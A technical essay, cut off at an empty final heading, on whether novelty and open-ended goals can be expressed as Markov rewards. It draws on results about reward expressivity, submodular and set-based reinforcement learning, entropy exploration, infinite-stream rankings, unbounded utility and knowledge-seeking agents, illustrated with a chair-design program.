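Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks Markov rewards can express. They considered three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They proved that each way can describe tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

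Another of their examples is easy to adapt to chairs. A program fills the left window of a shop and then the right window, each with a folding chair or a hanging chair. Either order is fine, but the windows must differ. The state tells the program only which window it is filling. Let f₁ and h₁ be the rewards for a folding and a hanging chair on the left, and f₂ and h₂ the (discounted) rewards on the right. Each mixed display has to beat each matching one, so

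f₁ + h₂ > f₁ + f₂

h₁ + f₂ > h₁ + h₂

The first line implies that h₂ is greater than f₂, and the second implies the opposite. No choice of rewards satisfies both.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward fitted each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no fitting reward. The share with a fitting reward fell as the acceptable policies varied more, although they warn that this trend may be specific to the environments they chose.

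*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be exactly the best ones under some Markov reward if and only if it contains every policy that chooses from a fixed list of good actions in each state, and no others. In the shop, both chairs would be on the list for both windows, so the matching displays would also count as best. For a similar reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. Likewise, an engineer can't get a program to vary its chairs at random by giving each chair a fixed reward.

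All these results take the description of the state as given. If the state for the right window also includes which chair is in the left window, a reward of 1 for a different chair and 0 for the same chair is enough.

### The axiom that novelty breaks

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from preferences over histories instead of policies. They were examining Richard Sutton's hypothesis that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. If an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function u over histories exists, and a reward follows from it directly. The reward for a step t after a history h is

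r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, because the intermediate terms cancel. So the novelty-seeker's goal can be turned into a reward. But computing this reward may require a complete memory of the history, which Bowling and colleagues point out may be too much for any bounded agent or observer.

For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that

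u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. An earlier step may weaken a later preference, but it may not reverse it.

Novelty does reverse the preference. Suppose the first display of the folding chair is worth 3, the first display of the hanging chair is worth 2, and repeats are worth nothing. For a single day, the folding chair is better by 1. If both options are preceded by a day of the folding chair, showing it again gives a total of 3 and showing the hanging chair gives 5, so the difference becomes −2. Satisfying the axiom would require γ(t) = −2, which isn't allowed. The other four axioms still hold, as they did for U, so the preference for novelty is coherent even though it fails the condition for a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues trace cases like the two shop windows to this fifth axiom.

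### A value for the whole collection

An engineer can assign a value to the whole collection of designs the program has produced, instead of to each step. Suppose chair A folds, stacks and is made of plywood, chair B is made of plywood and needs no screws, and chair C needs no screws and hangs from the ceiling. Only these five features matter, and the value of a collection is the number of different features in it.

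| Collection | Features covered | Value | Sum of the separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B and C | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 7 |

B adds 2 on its own but only 1 after A, because A already has the plywood. Giving each design a fixed score can't reproduce these values, or even the ranking. B and C are equally good alone, so they would need the same score, but then A with B would have to be as good as A with C, and it isn't.

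A set function F assigns a value to a collection as a whole. If S is the collection so far, the marginal gain of adding a design x is F(S with x) − F(S). This gain can depend on the order in which designs are added. For example, adding A, then B, then C might give gains of 3, 1 and 1, while adding C, then B, then A gives 2, 1 and 2. Both orders total 5. Someone who saw only the gains might think that the program valued A inconsistently, although F is the same in both cases.

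Coverage has diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. F is submodular if, whenever S is part of a larger collection T and x is not in T,

F(S with x) − F(S) ≥ F(T with x) − F(T)

A feature that is new to the larger collection, T, is also new to the smaller one, S, so a chair can't add more features to T than to S. F is also monotone, meaning that adding a chair never lowers its value.

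### Taking the largest gain each time

Finding the best ten designs out of a thousand by comparing every possible collection would take far too long. The greedy method instead adds whichever design brings the largest gain, and repeats this until it has ten. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1978 proof by Nemhauser and colleagues that the greedy collection is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best collection of the same size.

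To prove this, suppose the best set of k designs is worth V, and the greedy method has so far chosen a set S worth F(S). Adding all k of the best designs to S would close the shortfall V − F(S). Because returns diminish, at least one of those designs, added to S alone, would close at least 1/k of the shortfall. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the shortfall. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V is missing. This limit is 25 per cent for two designs and about 35 per cent for ten, and it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

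The method can also miss the best total in practice. Suppose design P has features 1, 2 and 3, Q has 4, 5 and 6, and R has 2, 3, 4 and 5. If we can keep only two designs, the greedy method takes R first and then gains one more feature from either of the others, for a total of 5. P and Q together would have given 6.

The proof requires F to be monotone and submodular, and an empty collection to be worth 0. The program must be able to compute the gains and be free to choose any remaining design at every step. The number of designs needn't be fixed in advance, because the guarantee holds at every size. The program's first ten designs are worth at least 63 per cent as much as the best set of ten, and its first hundred at least 63 per cent as much as the best set of a hundred.

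The guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a nearest-neighbour novelty score. The score has something like diminishing returns, because a candidate's distance to its nearest neighbour can't increase when the archive grows. But the scores may not be the gains of any set function. Suppose the archive contains a chair with a seat 40 cm high. If the program adds a 50 cm seat and then a 60 cm seat, each scores 10, for a total of 20. If it adds the 60 cm seat first, the scores are 20 and 10, for a total of 30. The final archive is the same either way, so no set function could give both totals.

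Adding up each member's distance to its nearest neighbour in the finished archive removes the dependence on order, but the sum isn't monotone, because adding a member can lower it. Seats at 40 and 60 cm are each 20 cm from their nearest neighbour, so the sum is 40. Adding a 50 cm seat makes all three distances 10, and the sum falls to 30. An engineer could instead count the whole-centimetre heights that lie within 5 cm of some chair's seat height in the archive. This count is a coverage function like the one for features, so the guarantee applies to it.

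### When one choice limits the next

The greedy method assumes that the program can pick any design at any time. But many programs make new designs by altering earlier ones, and a robot exploring a building can only enter an adjoining room. Suppose each new chair is an alteration of the last. The program can move to a chair with three new features that can't be altered further, or to a chair with one new feature that can be altered into another with ten more. The greedy method picks the first chair and gets 3 new features, while the second path gives 11. If the ten were a thousand, the greedy method would get less than 1 per cent as many features as the second path.

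Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general. Prajapat and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in which the reward is a monotone submodular function of everything the agent visits. They proved that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, even when every action has a deterministic result.

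They recover a guarantee when the returns don't diminish too much. An item can lose some of its stand-alone value because of the others, and the curvature c is the largest fraction that any item can lose. Their method guarantees a fraction 1 − c of the best value. In the chair example, B is worth 2 alone and nothing after A and C, so c is 1 and the guarantee is 0. The guarantee is also 0 under any objective that counts an exact copy as worthless, so the result is least useful for the strictest kinds of novelty.

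Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, and the method often did well in experiments. It uses marginal gains as rewards and improves the policy step by step. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with the same algorithm but gave each place a fixed reward. In a simulated car race, an agent earned reward for the parts of the track that its camera covered. The agent trained on marginal gains learned to drive round the track, while the one trained on fixed rewards learned to stay near the start, where it kept getting reward for the same view.

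Memory mattered in some of the tasks. In one, the agent started in a corridor between two rooms, with just enough time to explore both. An agent whose policy used only the time and its current position explored mainly one side, while an agent with access to its history learned to explore the other room as well.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) proves that when several agents share a submodular reward, even a single joint choice is hard to optimise. It also shows that choosing the agents' policies one after another still achieves at least half of the best value. This guarantee doesn't remove the difficulty above, where an early choice cuts off later ones.

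### Putting the archive into the state

For the two shop windows, recording the first chair in the state was enough. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, apply the same idea to exploration rewards. A common one is

β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and β sets the size of the reward. Another gives 1 for the first visit and 0 afterwards. An agent that can't see the counts finds that the same action earns less and less for no visible reason, and the best policy may need information that the agent doesn't have. Creus Castanyer and colleagues therefore add the counts to the state. The reward then becomes a fixed function of what the agent observes, and the agent can update the counts after each step without consulting the rest of its history.

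Agents that could observe the counts covered more of several mazes than agents that received the same rewards without observing them. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, three standard learning algorithms came close to the best possible result only when they had access to the counts. One of the three used a neural network with memory, which could in principle have learned to count. An established exploration method solved a harder set of mazes only unreliably, but it reached the goals consistently when the state included a summary of past visits.

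The results were more mixed on DeepSea, a test that gets harder as its grid grows. The researchers compared putting the counts in the state with training separate policies for exploring and for using what the agent has found. With a learning algorithm called DQN, putting the counts in the state raised the average score from 0.40 to 0.70 at size 20 and from 0.10 to 0.42 at size 30. But separate policies did better at size 14, scoring 0.95 against 0.78. With another algorithm, PPO, they also did much better at size 24, scoring 0.63 against 0.07. The researchers' claim of better results on the harder versions therefore rests mainly on DQN.

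This repair makes the set of states much larger. Each additional design doubles the number of possible records of which designs have appeared, so three designs allow eight records and twenty allow more than a million.

An open-ended program keeps adding designs, so a complete record of them grows without limit and the program eventually has to summarise it. Any summary of fixed size will lose information needed to judge novelty. Suppose the summary has 100 bits and there are 101 possible designs. There are twice as many possible records as summaries, so at least two different records share a summary. Some design is in one of these records but not the other, and the summary doesn't show which record is the real one, so the program will misjudge that design's novelty in one of the two cases.

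A summary can also mislead long before it is full. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested an exploration reward that fits a bell curve to past states and rewards states that are improbable under it. If the archive contains seats at 35 and 75 cm, the curve has a mean of 55 cm, where it peaks, and a standard deviation of 20 cm. A 55 cm seat would therefore get the lowest possible novelty score, even though the nearest seat in the archive is 20 cm away, and a copy of the 35 cm seat would score higher.

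Some novelty goals need only a limited memory. The program whose designs had to stay off display for two days needs to store only the last two displays, and with three designs there are nine combinations. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) discusses a general tool for such goals, the reward machine, which uses a finite number of internal states to record as much of the past as the reward requires. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding the machine's state to the agent's observations turns the task into an ordinary Markov one. But no finite machine is large enough if a design must never have appeared before and the number of designs is unlimited.

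Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, calculated how much a short memory costs. In their example, drones monitor roads. A road's value drops to zero after a visit and recovers to a fraction 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its full value after ℓ steps. The agents use a reward that takes account only of the current step and the last m steps. The best policy for that reward achieves at least

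1 − e^(−β(m + 1))

of the best possible value. If visitors regain interest in an old chair at a rate of β = 0.5 per day, a memory of three days guarantees about 86 per cent. With β = 0, only first visits count, and the guarantee is zero for any memory shorter than the whole run. An engineer can thus train a program to show chairs that people haven't seen lately with a modest memory, but chairs that nobody has ever seen require the full archive.

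### Maximum-entropy exploration

Another approach avoids the archive by asking the program to spread its time evenly. If d(x) is the share of time that the program spends on design x, the entropy of its behaviour is

H = −Σ d(x) log₂ d(x)

With two designs, entropy is 0 if the program always shows the same one, 0.81 bits if it divides its time three to one, and 1 bit if it divides it equally. Maximum-entropy exploration is the search for the policy with the highest entropy.

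Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, show that a fixed Markov reward can't express goals of this type. With two designs, for example, if the folding chair earns more, the best policy is to show it all the time, and if both chairs earn the same, every way of dividing the time between them is equally good. Zahavy and colleagues recast the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the rewards.

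*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) presents an earlier algorithm that gets within any chosen distance of the optimum for smooth objectives of this kind. It relies on one subroutine that estimates how often a policy visits each state and another that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues (2026) derive the reward from the distribution of visits and compute the policy without repeated trial runs. So far they have demonstrated this in deterministic grid worlds.

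Measuring entropy on the average of many runs can give a very different result from measuring it within each run. Suppose the program shows one chair a day for two days and tosses a coin each morning to choose between folding and hanging. Over many runs, each design appears half the time, so the average behaviour has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. But half of the runs show the same design on both days and have an entropy of 0, so the average entropy within a run is only 0.5 bits. A program that remembers the first day can show the other design on the second day and get 1 bit in every run.

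Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, prove the general version. A policy without memory can do as well as any other when the objective is the entropy of average behaviour, but memory is generally necessary when the objective is the entropy within a single run. Finding the best policy that uses memory is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

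The two versions also differ in coherence. Suppose one program always shows the folding chair and another always shows the hanging chair. The averaged version gives each program a value of 0, but it gives a coin toss between them a value of 1, because each chair then has an even chance of being on display. That violates Independence, which requires a gamble between two equally good options to be as good as either. The version for single runs is harder to optimise, but it computes the entropy of each history and then averages, so it is an expected utility and satisfies all four axioms.

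### Rewards for sets of outputs

Training language models raises a similar problem, because a model rewarded for each answer separately tends towards a single kind of answer. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced the name "set reinforcement learning" for methods that reward a group of outputs together, in a way that rewards for single outputs could not reproduce.

*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how such a reward can favour variety. The method scores each output in a set on several qualities, draws random weights for those qualities, and gives the set the score of its best member under those weights. Suppose chair P scores 1 for comfort and 0 for looks, Q scores 0 and 1, and R scores 0.6 on both. With equal weights, R is the best single chair. But if every division of the weights is equally likely, two copies of R average 0.6, P with R averages 0.68,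 and P with Q averages 0.75, so the best pair excludes R.

The methods also have to divide the credit for a set among its members. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives every output in the set the same credit. Applied to designs A, B and C, that would reward B as much as A, although A and C cover all five features without B. *SetPO* (2026) instead adds each output's marginal contribution to the set's diversity to its ordinary score. Measured in features, A would contribute 2, B 0 and C 1. *SPIRAL* (2026) credits an output with the average value of the sets that include it. For pairs, that gives A 4.5, B 3.5 and C 4. The last two methods rank the three designs in the same order, but before *SPIRAL* subtracts a baseline, B still gets substantial credit because it is paired with A or C.

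In set reinforcement learning, the model usually produces the members of a set independently, so it can't use one output to make another different. A program that chooses P or Q by coin toss gets both only half the time, and its sets average 0.625 instead of 0.75. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) describes a broader family of methods in which later attempts may depend on earlier ones. Such a program could draw Q because it had already drawn P.

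In the language-model methods, each set contains answers to one prompt, and the reward does not depend on earlier sets. A chair program could therefore earn full reward by producing the same pair of dissimilar chairs every week. To reward it for a third kind of chair, an engineer would have to include the earlier weeks' chairs in the set, which would then grow as fast as the archive.

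## Adding up value over a stream that never ends

A set function gives each new chair a marginal gain, and the gains for a week add up to the value of the week's work. Over an endless stream, the sum may not distinguish better programs from worse ones. Suppose one program produces a chair worth 1 every day, forever, and another produces a chair worth 2. Both totals are infinite, so an agent that compares totals must rate the programs equally, although the second does better every day. It would also rate the second program no lower if that program wasted its first thousand days.

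Economists ran into this problem when they tried to compare policies that affect an endless sequence of generations. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) surveys their attempts to solve it. In that literature, each number in a stream is the well-being of one generation. For the chair program, each number can be the value that one output adds to the history before it.

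### Discounting

Reinforcement learning usually avoids infinite totals with the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, the stream of 1s is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

and the stream of 2s is worth 20, so the better stream wins. But a program that produces 20 chairs worth 1 and then stalls forever gets 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 8.8, which is 88 per cent of the value of the endless stream. If it could raise the value of those 20 chairs to 1.2 by using up everything it needs to continue, it would do so, because that stream is worth 10.5. To this agent, the whole endless future after the twentieth chair is worth no more than a 14 per cent improvement in the first 20.

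A higher discount factor postpones the problem. At 0.99, it takes 210 outputs instead of 20 to reach 88 per cent of the total weight. Lauwers gives an example in which a higher factor only delays the destruction of a forest that a society depends on. If every generation cuts a sustainable amount, each gets a utility of 0.25 forever. If instead n generations hold back, they get 0.1 each, and the next n can cut at full capacity and get 1 each, but this destroys the forest and every later generation gets 0. Suppose the discounted sum is scaled so that a constant stream of 0.25 is worth 0.25. At γ = 0.9, destroying the forest after 16 generations is worth 0.30, which is more than preserving it. At γ = 0.99, the best plan of this type destroys it after about 158 generations and is still worth 0.30.

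Discounting has a stronger justification than convenience, though. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about preferences over an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Lauwers sets out a later version of the result, from 1972, with five postulates:

- A small enough change to the outputs can't overturn a strict ranking of two streams.
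- In at least one case, changing only the first output makes a stream better.
- How two streams compare doesn't depend on outputs that they have in common.
- If two streams begin with the same output, deleting it and moving everything else forward leaves their ranking as it was.
- A stream that is at least as good at every step is at least as good overall.

Any complete and transitive ranking of bounded streams that satisfies all five postulates is a discounted sum, with some γ between 0 and 1. The fourth postulate is attractive for a program that makes long plans, because it keeps the program's ranking of plans from changing merely because time has passed. Lauwers considers the third postulate unrealistic. It would fail if the stream were made up of the chairs themselves, because a folding chair is worth less after another folding chair. It can hold for a stream of marginal gains, which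 already take the earlier chairs into account.

The postulates don't determine γ, and small differences in it have large effects. In a table that Lauwers reproduces, a dollar invested now has to return $16 after 200 years to be worthwhile if the yearly factor is 0.9862, and $206 if it is 0.9737.

### Averages and running totals

A long-run average gives early and late outputs the same weight. We divide the total value of the first n outputs by n and find the number the result approaches as n grows. The stream of 1s averages 1 and the stream of 2s averages 2. A stream that stalls averages 0, even if it stalls after twenty million outputs.

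A finite delay also has no effect on the average. A program that does nothing for a million days and then produces a chair worth 2 every day has an average of 2, the same as a program that starts at once. Economists call this "dictatorship of the future", because only the long-run behaviour of a stream affects its rank.

Overtaking, which economists introduced in 1965, compares running totals. One stream beats another if its total is ahead from some point on and stays ahead. The stream of 2s then beats the stream of 1s, an endless stream beats one that stalls, and starting today beats starting in ten days. This seems to be just what we want, but some pairs have no winner. Compare 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0… with 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2…:

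| Outputs so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0… | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total of 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2… | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The lead changes with every output, forever. Overtaking doesn't rank the streams as equal either, so it violates Completeness.

Other rules can compare these two streams, but their results differ. Averaging ranks them equally, since both have a long-run average of 1. Discounting always ranks the first stream higher, by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. Lauwers describes a family of rules that compare totals only at regular intervals. If we compare them after every second output, the second stream is always ahead by 1.

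Looking at regular intervals makes the order of outputs within each interval irrelevant, and this conflicts with Koopmans' fourth postulate. Lauwers proves it with a short example. Take the streams

b = 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0…

c = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1…

If we compare the outputs in pairs, streams b and c are equally good, because each pair in either stream contains one 1 and one 0. Both streams begin with a 0. After that first day, b continues with 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1… and c continues with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0…. When we pair the remaining outputs, b has two 1s in its first pair and one in each later pair, while c has one in every pair. The program now ranks b strictly above c, although all that has happened is a bad day common to both streams.

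### Plans that always improve with delay

A program that can improve itself faces a further difficulty. Suppose it starts with a skill of 1. Each day it either produces a chair worth its current skill or spends the day raising its skill by 1. Under overtaking, one more day of improvement is always better. From day 21 onward, for example, a plan with ten days of improvement has a higher total than a plan with nine. But a program that follows this reasoning every day never produces a chair, and its total stays at 0.

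Kenneth Arrow used a similar example to argue against giving all generations equal weight. In Lauwers's account, an investment by the first generation yields benefits forever. Without discounting, the total gain exceeds any finite sacrifice, so the best plan comes close to sacrificing that generation.

At γ = 0.9, the chair program does stop preparing. At skill s, producing chairs from now on is worth 10s, while improving for a day first is worth 0.9 × 10 × (s + 1) = 9s + 9, which is more only while s is below 9. The program improves for eight days and then produces chairs worth 9 forever. Discounting makes the program productive but also ends its improvement, even though it could keep getting better.

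The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed combining a discounted sum with a term for long-run behaviour, so that neither the present nor the distant future alone determines how streams are ranked. Suppose we score a stream by averaging its discounted value at γ = 0.9, scaled as in the forest example, and its long-run average. A stream that stalls after 20 outputs then scores 0.44, instead of 0.88 under discounting alone, while the endless stream scores 1. Now suppose the program produces chairs worth 1 and can switch to a method that requires ten days without output and then yields chairs worth 2. Switching today scores 1.35. Switching in ten days scores 1.45, because the lost days count for less and the long-run average is unaffected. Later switches approach 1.5 but never reach it, and never switching scores only 1, so the agent has no best plan even though every plan has a definite score.

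The missing condition is a form of continuity, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The score above violates this condition, because a plan to switch in a thousand years is identical to never switching until then, yet scores about 0.5 more. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires continuity for this reason when it generalises AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments, to goals other than a sum of rewards. In the paper's example of a utility function without continuity, the agent should certainly take a particular action at some time, but it always does better to wait one more step.

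### What the theorems rule out

Several theorems show that even a cleverer rule mostly can't avoid the kind of trouble these rules run into. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined how far various axioms lead to impatience. According to Lauwers, the central result, which Diamond credited to Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking of streams has all three of the following properties. The first is that swapping the values of any two outputs makes no difference, so the ranking treats all dates alike. The second is that raising the value of one output without lowering any other always makes the stream better. The third is that small changes can't overturn a strict ranking.

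Basu and Mitra (2003) dropped the last property, which is the most technical, and instead required that a single real number represent the value of each stream. They found that this too is impossible if the ranking treats dates alike and counts every improvement. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, extended the result to overtaking. No utility function reproduces its rankings, even if we consider only the pairs that overtaking can rank.

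A complete ranking that treats dates alike and counts every improvement does exist if it doesn't have to assign each stream a number. Svensson proved this in 1980 using the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without saying how to find it. Lauwers and Zame later showed that such a ranking has no explicit description, even if every output is worth 0 or 1 and the ranking only has to count improvements that occur at infinitely many dates. An engineer therefore can't program it. Discounting doesn't treat dates alike, averages miss some improvements, and overtaking can't compare some streams.

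Equal treatment in these theorems means that a finite number of swaps doesn't change how good a stream is. If the same held for infinitely many swaps, we would have to say that a stream in which 99 of every 100 chairs are good is no better than one in which only 1 in 100 is good, which is absurd. Both streams contain infinitely many good chairs and infinitely many bad ones, so we could rearrange the first to get the second.

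In the economic debate, equal treatment of generations is a moral demand because later generations are people too. That reason doesn't apply to chairs, so an engineer may reasonably decide that a chair made next century matters less than one made today. But it would then be odd to call endless production the point of the system.

### Value without an upper limit

Discounting keeps totals finite if no single output can be worth more than some fixed amount. If values can grow without limit, they may grow faster than discounting shrinks them. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the discounted value of chairs that get 20 per cent better every day is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 each day, so the sum is infinite again.

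Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose a new technique produces a chair worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. An agent couldn't use expected utility to choose between two such techniques.

A sufficiently open-minded agent cannot avoid techniques like this, as de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009). His agent gives some probability to every computable environment. Its utility depends on what it observes, such as an editor's marks, and a program can find a way to exceed any upper limit on those marks. He proved that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the marks can also fall without limit, it is always undefined.

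The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast utilities grow. The agent gives a probability to each program on a list of all those that might be generating the marks. De Blanc assumes that these probabilities don't shrink along the list faster than some computable function. But the largest number that one of the first n programs can print grows faster than any computable function of n, because even a short program can run for an extremely long time before it prints its answer. So for infinitely many programs, the utility is larger than 1 divided by the program's probability, and each of these programs adds at least 1 to the expected utility. The agent can't avoid the problem by choosing different chairs, because the programs in the proof produce their marks whatever it does.

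De Blanc lists several ways out. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its observations. Its utility function could also be uncomputable, such as a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length has no upper limit, but he says that its expected value is finite. In the prior he uses as an illustration, program number i has a probability of about 2⁻ⁱ, and writing down i takes only about log₂ i bits, so the complexities grow much more slowly than the probabilities shrink. Kolmogorov complexity is the only one of his examples that resembles a goal of novelty, but no program can compute it, and it is highest for sequences with the least pattern.

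The simplest solution is to bound utility. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), concluded that computable utility functions have convergent expected utilities if and only if they are bounded.

Bounding total value creates a problem for an agent that is supposed to continue forever. Suppose a collection of N good chairs is worth 1 − 0.99ᴺ, so that more chairs are always better but no collection is worth more than 1. After a thousand chairs, everything the program could ever add is worth only 0.00004. It would refuse a chance to keep inventing forever if that carried a one in 10,000 risk of losing the existing collection. Its preferences would be coherent, but in practice it would usually put protecting its collection ahead of adding to it.

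### How much there is to learn

A program whose objective is to learn may run out of things to learn. For example, compression progress stops once the compressor has found every pattern in the history.

We can calculate the limit for an ideal Bayesian observer. Suppose she knows that one of 2²⁰ rules, about a million, generates the stream, and she considers them equally likely. Her prior for each rule, the probability she gives it before seeing any evidence, is then 2⁻²⁰. An observation that excludes half of the remaining rules gives her 1 bit of information. After 20 such observations only the true rule is left, and she has nothing more to learn about which rule it is.

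The same limit applies if the rules are not equally likely and the evidence is noisy. What she has learned in favour of the truth, in bits, is

log₂ (current probability of the truth / prior probability of the truth)

The current probability can't exceed 1, so if the prior was 2⁻²⁰, her net gain can't exceed 20 bits, however long she watches. Misleading evidence may lower the probability for a while, but the recovery only cancels that loss.

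In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed an agent to gather as much of this kind of information as possible. It works for any countable list of possible environments. They showed that it does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into traps it can't leave. An earlier agent designed by Orseau sought observations it considered improbable. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), that agent works badly in environments that involve chance, because noise distracts it from finding out which environment it is in. Agents rewarded for prediction error are distracted by the noisy television in the same way.

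The newer agent gets no reward from watching the television, but its total reward is limited. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploring against using what they know, because exploring is their only goal. If the true environment had a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, such an agent could earn 20 bits of reward over its lifetime, after which all actions would be equally good to it.

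The limit applies only to an observer with unlimited computing power. A real program can keep gaining by thinking longer about data it already has, as with the encrypted puzzles. The limit also covers only what can be learned about the rule behind the stream. In the random walk, an observer who knows that the coin is fair still sees a new toss every day, but she learns nothing general from it. Most importantly for open-ended systems, the observer must have given the truth a prior above zero. If the world contains infinitely many independent unknown quantities, perhaps no complete description of it has a positive prior, and the supply of information can then be endless.

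### The information that a reward requires

Endless information isn't necessarily useful. A program could keep measuring the grain of one plank more and more exactly forever. Zhu and Van Roy ask how much information an agent needs to earn a given reward. They study bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward whose average depends only on that action and on some unknown facts, θ. Past actions don't affect which actions are available or what rewards they give.

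They define the bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ as

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among choices A with an expected reward of at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much the agent's choice reveals about the facts. Suppose exactly one of eight chair designs has value 1 and the others have value 0, with each equally likely to be the good one. Choosing with no information yields an average value of 1/8, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is 0. To get a value of 1 every time, the agent must always identify the right design among the eight, which takes 3 bits. To average 1/2, it needs about 0.6 bits.

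By this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its reward at a steady rate. Formally, the average of B over the first T steps must grow at least in proportion to T.

Most of the bandits that researchers usually study fail the test:

| Type of bandit | What it could mean for chairs | Limit on the average bit-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | Eight fixed designs | 3 bits, the information needed to name one of the eight |
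| Linear, with d dimensions and Gaussian noise | The mark is a weighted sum of d measurements | Grows no faster than d × log T |
| Gaussian process, under standard assumptions | Chairs with similar measurements get similar marks | Grows more slowly than T |
| Infinitely many independent actions with the same prior | An endless supply of unrelated designs | log T, or about 20 bits after a million trials |

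The last case may be surprising, because the agent never runs out of designs. But after a million trials it has tried at most a million of them, and 20 bits are enough to identify the best one. Finding one good design doesn't help it find or improve another. It can collect a lot of information about the bad ones, but that information doesn't raise its reward.

The number of actions and the information gained can therefore both be infinite without making the environment open-ended. If rewards contain no noise, even one trial can yield infinite information, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. An agent choosing among eight designs still needs only 3 bits of that information.

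### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes, the insatiable linear bandit. For example, the program might build a chair at each step, choosing any finite number of optional features from an endless list. Feature i has an unknown value θᵢ, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is the sum of the selected features' values, plus noise.

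Since the average value is −1, adding an unknown feature costs 1 on average. But about 16 per cent of features have a positive value. Once the program knows a feature's value, it can keep the feature if the value is positive and leave it out otherwise, which adds

E[max(θᵢ, 0)] ≈ 0.083

to the reward at each step. Without noise, one trial is enough to learn a feature's value, and the trial pays for itself after about 12 further steps. There is always another feature to try, and what the program learned about earlier ones stays useful because it can combine them all in one chair.

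Higher rewards also really do require more information. Let x be the average number of features that the program selects, and I the information in its choice, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Zhu and Van Roy prove that

expected reward ≤ −x + √(2xI)

The first term is the loss from selecting x features blindly, and the second limits the improvement that information can bring. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of I/2 when x = I/2, so each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information. An expected reward of 10 therefore requires at least 20 nats, or about 29 bits.

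### Why the usual algorithm fails

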